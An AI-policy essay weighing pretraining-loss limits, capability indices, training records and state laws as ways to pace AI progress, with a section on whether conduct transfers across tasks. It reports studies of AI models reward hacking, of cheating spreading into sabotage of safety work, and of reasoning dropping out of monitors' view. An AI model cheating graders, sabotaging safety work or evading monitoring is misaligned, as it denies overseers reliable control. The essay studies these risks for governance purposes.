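GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining then barely improved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. The loss has since fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026)).

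The case for pretraining loss is that it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before RL begins, when they can still decide not to go further.

Pachocki also named four problems, listed in Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to specific dangers, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text, but they are more worried about progress after pretraining.

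### Did progress speed up in February 2026?

How soon a limit would take effect depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, got the sevenfold speed-up mentioned earlier by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's released models. Before February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 per year, and afterwards by about 0.156 per year. Other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

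Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about 17 months at the old rate. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be urgent or irrelevant for now, depending on which trend continues.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that delayed improvements could explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

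If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's two rates. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the earlier rate and about a quarter of the recent one.

Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because its pretraining did not stall in the same way. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate is probably a little too high, because it is measured from a release date to the date of an unreleased model. Anthropic's progress therefore also seems to have sped up, but by a factor of about two rather than seven. This is consistent with catching up explaining much, but not all, of OpenAI's break. The two companies'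 losses can't be compared directly, since each measures them on its own data.

It is also puzzling that neither ECI nor METR's own Capability Index shows a break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers suggested, in a research note of 5 December, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write at length, so their scores combine progress in lowering loss with progress in using output tokens.

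OpenAI's earlier gains would then have come mostly from better use of long reasoning, and its 2026 gains more from pretraining. If one source of progress slowed as the other sped up, the index could rise steadily. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Scoring all the models again with the same tight limit on output tokens would help test it. If METR is right, those scores should show a clearer break in 2026.

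### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. The table shows some of them beside Anthropic's version of ECI, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
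| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also thinks it tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities. But he objects that it doesn't set an upper bound, and he gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

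Pretraining loss does not measure the capability that RL adds. A regulatory limit set between the pretraining losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points.

These examples could reflect the one-time switch to long reasoning, but the later Claude models suggest that post-training still matters after it. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.24 would have stopped the internal August model but allowed Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher. But these gaps are smaller than those in the earlier examples, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of them came from RL.

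The second drawback is that developers can make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, and a company could change the last part of pretraining or add other training objectives in ways that raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler versions they would have to read the training code and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out its full capabilities. They would also have to decide whether an unusual training objective was evasion or honest research.

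The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers to rely more on RL. They could train a smaller, cheaper base model with much more RL, or move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because optimising hard for a flawed reward encourages reward hacking. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has found evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

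Kaplan also gives misalignment scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. The scores fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison doesn't directly test whether more RL makes a model less safe, because it varied the strength of the base model and not the amount of RL.

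Stronger pretraining has risks of its own. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving RL unlimited.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a capability score taken after training (such as ECI), a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan would combine this with Amodei's proposal that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait would begin after RL, so it would cover gains from any stage of training.

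### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov finds that open reasoning models gain 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss, while the best of them gain 13.3 a year overall. If the same ratio holds for closed models, freezing loss would, as a rough estimate, cut progress to about 52% of its current speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Over two years, the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27.

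Ivanov calls this the most that a limit could achieve, because developers could also make their losses look artificially high. They would probably also move staff and computing from pretraining to RL, which would raise the 6.9 figure. But returns to RL might shrink if the base model stayed the same. The developers of the open models never faced that constraint, because they could always move to a better base.

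If RL mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, a fixed base model limits what RL can achieve, though for long tasks like the earlier 40-step example, that limit could be very high. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

They also worry about methods that developers discover but can't use while a limit lasts. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for the limit to end, could apply them all at once and quickly return close to the old trend. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods. They still support the proposal because it would buy some time and set a standard that developers could improve, but they would prefer it to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

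### Capability indices and held-out tests

An index measures a model after RL, so it can include gains that compute and loss miss. One example is the faster growth in ECI after reasoning models arrived, a speed-up that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts at 90%. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may come from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, RL could explain part of what METR attributed to AI speeding up Anthropic's research.

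However, an index is a poor basis for a precise limit. Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro is 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, about the same as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's November model. Scores also depend on how the tester runs a model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public set-up. A regulator would have to specify the tools and the number of output tokens, or developers could dispute every result near the limit.

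The units used to measure progress are also a problem. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit on the time horizon's growth rate would therefore be stricter at some levels of ability than at others.

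Training towards the tests makes any such score harder to interpret. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that 97 of the 170 tasks behind METR's measure come from a collection in which about 34% of tasks have public solutions. Models may have seen some of these in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so a developer could raise its result by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. With 14 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is

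$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{14}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points. Getting that down to 3 points would take about 280 independent tasks.

High test scores help developers market their models, so developers have reason to train towards public tests, and the scores may overstate what the models can do elsewhere. A regulatory limit on scores would give developers a reason to keep them low instead. Kaplan argues that a developer could lower its ECI score only by making its product worse or by lying, and that auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This is mostly right if training transfers well, since a model that improves at paid work will also improve on the tests. If transfer is weak, a developer could stop training on the kinds of task in the index and stay below the limit while still improving its model at the work customers pay for.

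Secret tests prevent developers from training on the exact questions, but developers can still choose which subjects to train on. Evaluators could address this by picking some of the subjects to test at random after training has finished, from a list much longer than any one index covers. Developers then wouldn't know which abilities to leave untrained. The tests would cost more, because someone would have to write tasks for every subject on the list.

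### Choosing a measure when transfer is uncertain

If transfer is strong, a capability index is a good main trigger. Suppose an index averages 40 tests, and RL on one subject raises that subject's test by 40 points. With a transfer ratio of 0.5, the other 39 tests rise by 20 points each, and the average rises by 20.5. Subjects outside the index would tend to improve too, so regulators would get some warning of abilities they hadn't tested. Pretraining loss would be least reliable as a limit in this case, because RL on a few subjects could make a model much better at nearly everything without changing its loss.

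With no transfer, the same RL raises the average by only 1 point, and not at all if the subject isn't in the index. A model could therefore become dangerous at one thing without coming near the limit. Regulators would need a separate test for each ability that worried them, and a list of what the developer had trained on would help them decide where to look. A loss limit would be better at slowing general progress in this case, since developers would have to train each further ability separately, but it still wouldn't stop them from training a particular dangerous one.

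Testing a model for specific dangerous abilities after RL, with a fixed allowance of tools and tokens, works whether or not RL transfers to unseen tasks, because the tests don't depend on how the model acquired those abilities. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research also works in both cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of that research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures directly track the most important route to rapid progress, although a developer's own estimate of AI's contribution is easier to dispute than a test score.

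Compute and loss are still useful for deciding when to run these tests. A threshold of $10^{25}$ operations could identify the developers that have to take part, and an unusual fall in loss could prompt an evaluation before RL begins. Neither should exempt a model from testing after RL. Regulators would have to repeat the tests after any substantial further RL, even if it added little to total compute, since R1's 18% was enough to produce about a year's progress.

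## Which safeguards depend on the answer

Compute and loss thresholds determine which models regulators examine. The other safeguards are tests for dangerous abilities, disclosure and audits, rules on internal use, and training that shapes how a model behaves. The right design for most of them depends on whether RL transfers to unseen tasks.

### Testing for abilities that nobody trained

If transfer is weak, a record of training tasks gives early warning, because somebody has to build environments for a dangerous skill, or for something close to it, before a model can learn it. Evaluators can then concentrate on hazards related to the recorded tasks. If transfer is strong, a dangerous ability can appear without any related task in the record, so evaluators have to test for every hazard they can think of, and test again after each substantial round of training.

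In April 2026, Anthropic reported what looks like strong transfer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes tests of how well the company's models write exploits, which turn a flaw in a program into control over it. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was repeated. In a second test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets.

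Carlini and colleagues write that they did not "explicitly" train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Outside evidence supports the size of the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws was less clear, because companies probably also spent much more on looking for them once they had the model.

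*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests another explanation, that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks. Attacks suit RL well because there is plenty of free software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Mythos Preview also improved far more in security than in most other areas, which the essay treats as a sign of targeted training.

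The essay doesn't address Anthropic's statement to the contrary. A sudden jump on one kind of task is also weak evidence of targeted training. In the earlier 40-step example, making each step more reliable turned a hopeless task into one the model usually completed. General improvements could have had the same effect on exploits, which also take many steps.

Still, the word "explicitly" does not rule out a good deal of related practice. A model that trains on bug repair learns to read unfamiliar code, run it and work out why it crashes, which are all skills an exploit writer needs. Even on Anthropic's account, this is transfer to a new task type within programming, so it provides little evidence about whether training on code could produce a dangerous skill in biology.

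Opus 4.6's two successes were an early warning that only a large test was likely to detect. If its true success rate was 0.5%, a test with 20 attempts had about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 87% for a test with 400 attempts.

The date of the test matters too. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks were too easy to show the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, has had to keep making its cyber tests harder since 2023, moving from questioning models in chat to simulating multi-step attacks on networks.

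### What a record of training would reveal

A list of the kinds of tasks used to train Mythos Preview would have narrowed the dispute about it. If the list included exploit writing, the model's jump in ability could easily have come from direct training, and regulators could check whether other developers also train on exploit writing. If the list included only ordinary software work, regulators would know that any developer with good coding environments might produce a model with similar skills.

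If transfer is strong, the same list can mislead. On Anthropic's account, an inspector who read it before the tests would have seen coding, reasoning and long autonomous tasks, none of which gave particular reason for alarm. So regulators can safely use a training record to add tests, but not to drop any.

A duty to report purchases of environments would be easier to enforce, because the seller keeps its own books. But it would miss a lot of training:

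- Developers build many environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".
- Some environments probably come from partnerships with software companies, such as Anthropic's with Benchling on biology workflows. The contract may not mention environments at all.
- Models generate environments in bulk. Nobody sold DeepSeek the 1,827 that its agent produced.
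- Safety tests can double as training material. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* suggests that Anthropic could easily have converted its own cyber evaluations into environments.

A spending threshold would not help much, since the tasks for a hazardous skill need not cost more than an ordinary quarterly contract.

A useful record would cover every stage after pretraining, like the list needed for a clean test of transfer. Otherwise a developer could move a sensitive subject from RL into supervised fine-tuning and omit it from the record. Each entry would give the subject, the type of grader and the approximate number of tasks.

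### What the state laws require

None of the three American state laws on frontier models requires such a record. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, the model's intended uses and summaries of their risk assessments. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same requirements, plus a disclosure statement naming the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither law requires developers to disclose what kinds of task they trained on or which environments they bought.

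Illinois goes further on audits. Under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. However, the audit checks whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own framework, so an auditor would have a clear reason to ask for training records only if the framework depended on them.

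A developer could create that reason voluntarily by promising in its framework to keep a list of training subjects and consult it when choosing tests. The states may also be able to ask about training subjects. Under both the Illinois text and the New York law, the disclosure statement must contain all the information the responsible office requires, though it is unclear whether that covers training subjects.

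The closest existing duty is in another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including who owns them, what purpose they serve and whether the developer bought or licensed them (McConihe and Cohen, 2026). Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed only general categories, such as public information, data from partners and synthetic data. The "synthetic data" category could include both reworded encyclopedia articles and thousands of simulated break-ins.

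An environment consists largely of software and a grader, so whether it counts as a dataset is also debatable. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that AB 2013 sets no specific penalty, and that xAI has sued California's attorney general to challenge the law's constitutionality. A duty to report training subjects would probably meet the same objections about trade secrets. Confidential reporting to an auditor would avoid some of them, but outside researchers would know no more than they do now.

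### Use inside the company before release

A developer can rely on a model for its own work long before the public can use it. Anthropic says in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agentic work while only certain customers had access. AI could speed up its own development mainly through such internal use. A model that generates training data can also pass its faults to later models. Rules that apply only at release would not address either risk.

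The state laws partly cover internal use. Under SB 53, a company must assess the risks, including the risk that the model gets around internal oversight, before it uses a frontier model extensively (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By default, developers in all three states send the government a summary of such assessments every three months. That could be too slow when transfer is strong. For example, Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6 as much weaker at exploiting flaws went out of date in a month.

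Reed observes that company safety frameworks used to track whether a model could copy itself and adapt, but shifted in 2024 and 2025 towards automated AI research as the main threat. Reed thinks the growing focus on internal use and automated research "may well be misplaced". If models learn most work only through deployment, new abilities will appear among customers, where regulators can see them.

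Mythos Preview is evidence against the view that internal use needs no safeguards. It became good at exploits before its release, and Anthropic's staff could measure this on software that anyone can download. Coding is already an exception to Reed's argument, but a large one, since it includes both cyberattacks and much of AI research.

Reed's view is more persuasive for dangerous skills that a model needs feedback from people or the physical world to learn, such as manipulating an election. For these, regulators might learn more by monitoring how customers use a model than by inspecting the developer. If transfer is weak, internal rules can therefore focus on the subjects a developer can train a model on in private. But if transfer is strong, training a model to code might also give it other dangerous abilities, and the rules need to cover those too.

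### The bargaining power of data-holders

If models need real records of work, the firms and states that hold those records can demand something in return for access. Reed argues that they have far more power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as a state that already uses it. Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most. Europe could be in a similar position, because its science and industry have built up a rich stock of data.

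This power shrinks as transfer improves. Suppose a skill is worth $V$ to a developer, and the model already gets a fraction $t$ of it from training on other things. The most that the developer should pay for the missing data is

$$(1-t)\,V$$

For a skill worth $100 million, that is $90 million when $t$ is 0.1 and $20 million when $t$ is 0.8.

A holder of records can charge close to the maximum only if nobody else can supply similar ones. Few countries have drone warfare records like Ukraine's, but many hospitals have records of the same treatments, so a developer can make them compete on price. European firms would have to negotiate together, perhaps through their governments, to get much more than the cost of preparing the data. Reed also suggests that developers might take over whole industries one at a time and produce the data themselves.

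Companies can use access as leverage too. Barber and Denain report that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Data holders have the most leverage before the first sale, because their records are hard to remove from a model once a developer has trained on them. They could ask for payment with each new model, or for safety tests as a condition of use. But bargaining power alone is not a safeguard, since a holder may sell to the highest bidder. A state that sells combat data, for instance, could speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

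### Whether conduct transfers more widely than skill

Training also affects a model's conduct, such as whether it cheats, admits uncertainty or accepts correction. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined how bad conduct spreads. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how good conduct spreads, describes the Anthropic study's design. The Anthropic team gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks during pretraining, then ran RL in environments where they could cheat. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work.

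One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model to misbehave. This makes the model less likely to misbehave when those instructions are absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the wider damage from reward hacking. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats on request is still following instructions, so training strengthens obedience rather than dishonesty.

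Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct also transfers. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 subjects such as law, education and health, each with criteria for grading the response. They replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the ordinary mixture alone. They then repeated the experiment with different data or rewards in the 5%.

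| What made up the 5% | Tested on | Compared with ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in 12 subjects | 53 independent evaluations | 44 better, average gain of 9.1 points |
| Good conduct, without health or science | 10 health and mental-health evaluations | Similar gains to the full version |
| Good conduct in health only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 better, average gain of 11.3 points |
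| The full set of conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain |

The last row shows that the conversations alone were not enough, since rewarding good conduct in the same conversations significantly improved 7 of the 10 scores. The health-only result is the best evidence of transfer. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, the health-only model's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is a large improvement from training on medical conversations, but the model is still far from trustworthy.

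On the kind of conversation it was trained on, the full version improved by 20.1 points, from 0.406 to 0.607. Dividing its 9.1-point gain elsewhere by 20.1 gives a transfer ratio of about 0.45. By this rough comparison, conduct transferred much better than skills did in the agent experiments, where the ratios were close to zero, and about as well as reasoning did in Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment when the planning test is excluded. On the 16 evaluations based on real users' data, however, the average gain was only 3.6 points, a ratio of 0.18.

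Refusals explain some of the change but not most of it. After the special training, the model refused 23.9% of alignment test questions, up from 13.2%, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions that both models answered, the specially trained one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Luck in the training runs is harder to rule out, because the reported error bars cover variation between test questions but not between repeated runs. The model with 5% conduct data also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark, which is a surprising result of training on good conduct, although it might have helped the model work more carefully. But the helpfulness run scored about the same as the baseline, so the baseline was probably not an unusually bad run.

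Training in conduct, such as honesty, is likely to transfer more widely than training in skills. A model that gives a dishonest answer can usually give an honest one, so training only has to change which one it gives, and the choice between them arises in every subject. Better medical work often requires medical knowledge, which training for honesty does not provide.

But conduct can also depend on the setting. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, RL strengthened a character that answered correctly under one label and refused under another. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.11 between alignment tests across OpenAI's models. If good conduct were a single trait, a model that did well on one test would do well on most others.

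If safety training transfers to unseen tasks, a developer may not need to train a model to be honest in each profession separately. The developer still has to test the model's conduct in each setting where a failure would be serious. It also has to treat a grader that models can fool as a threat to their conduct on all tasks, not just the one being graded.

Good conduct learned through RL may also survive some later tampering. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then measured their alignment outside health. The average score fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through RL, but by only 0.10 for the model trained with RL on good conduct. Because the first model had no RL at all, this comparison can't rule out that ordinary RL would have given the same protection.

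The worst combination for safety would be skills that transfer well to new settings and good conduct that doesn't, because a model could then do harm there with no trained restraint. OpenAI's results are mildly encouraging on this, but they come from one company testing its own models.

### Measures worth having under either answer

Several safeguards are useful whether or not skills transfer, although their costs differ.

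| Measure | Cost if transfer is weak | Cost if transfer is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests for every known hazard | Tests for abilities that never appear | The price of the tests, which are then essential |
| Training records for auditors | Paperwork and a risk of leaks | The same, plus false reassurance if regulators use the records to skip tests |
| Tests before heavy internal use | Delay, often for little benefit outside coding and AI research | Delay, in exchange for an early warning |
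| Checks for graders that models can fool | Engineering time | Engineering time |

Broad testing looks affordable, at least for software. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand attempts to find flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. If a typical test costs that much, testing for 30 hazardous skills at six points in training would cost $3.6 million, while testing for only the three that appear in the training record would cost $360,000. A regulator who wrongly assumed weak transfer would save about $3.2 million per model but might miss another model like Mythos. That saving is small next to the $100 million in credits that Anthropic has offered, at most, to help companies secure their software. Tests in biology can cost much more because they may need experts or a laboratory, which makes it harder to choose between broad and targeted testing.

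Delay may be the larger burden. If a developer produces a new internal model every three months and tests each for two weeks before using it heavily, it goes without heavy use of its best model about 15% of the time. A company will be reluctant to accept this unless its rivals do too. Starting the tests during training would shorten the wait, but the developer would still need to check the final version, which can be much more capable than earlier ones.

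Training records take little effort to keep, and developers must already have most of the information. They are least useful when transfer is strong, but even then evaluators could use them to find out how strong it is, by testing the model on subjects the developer left out of training.

Checking graders is the easiest measure to justify. Even if nothing transfers, a grader that rewards cheating damages the skill it was meant to teach and wastes compute. If conduct transfers, the model may also cheat on unrelated tasks.
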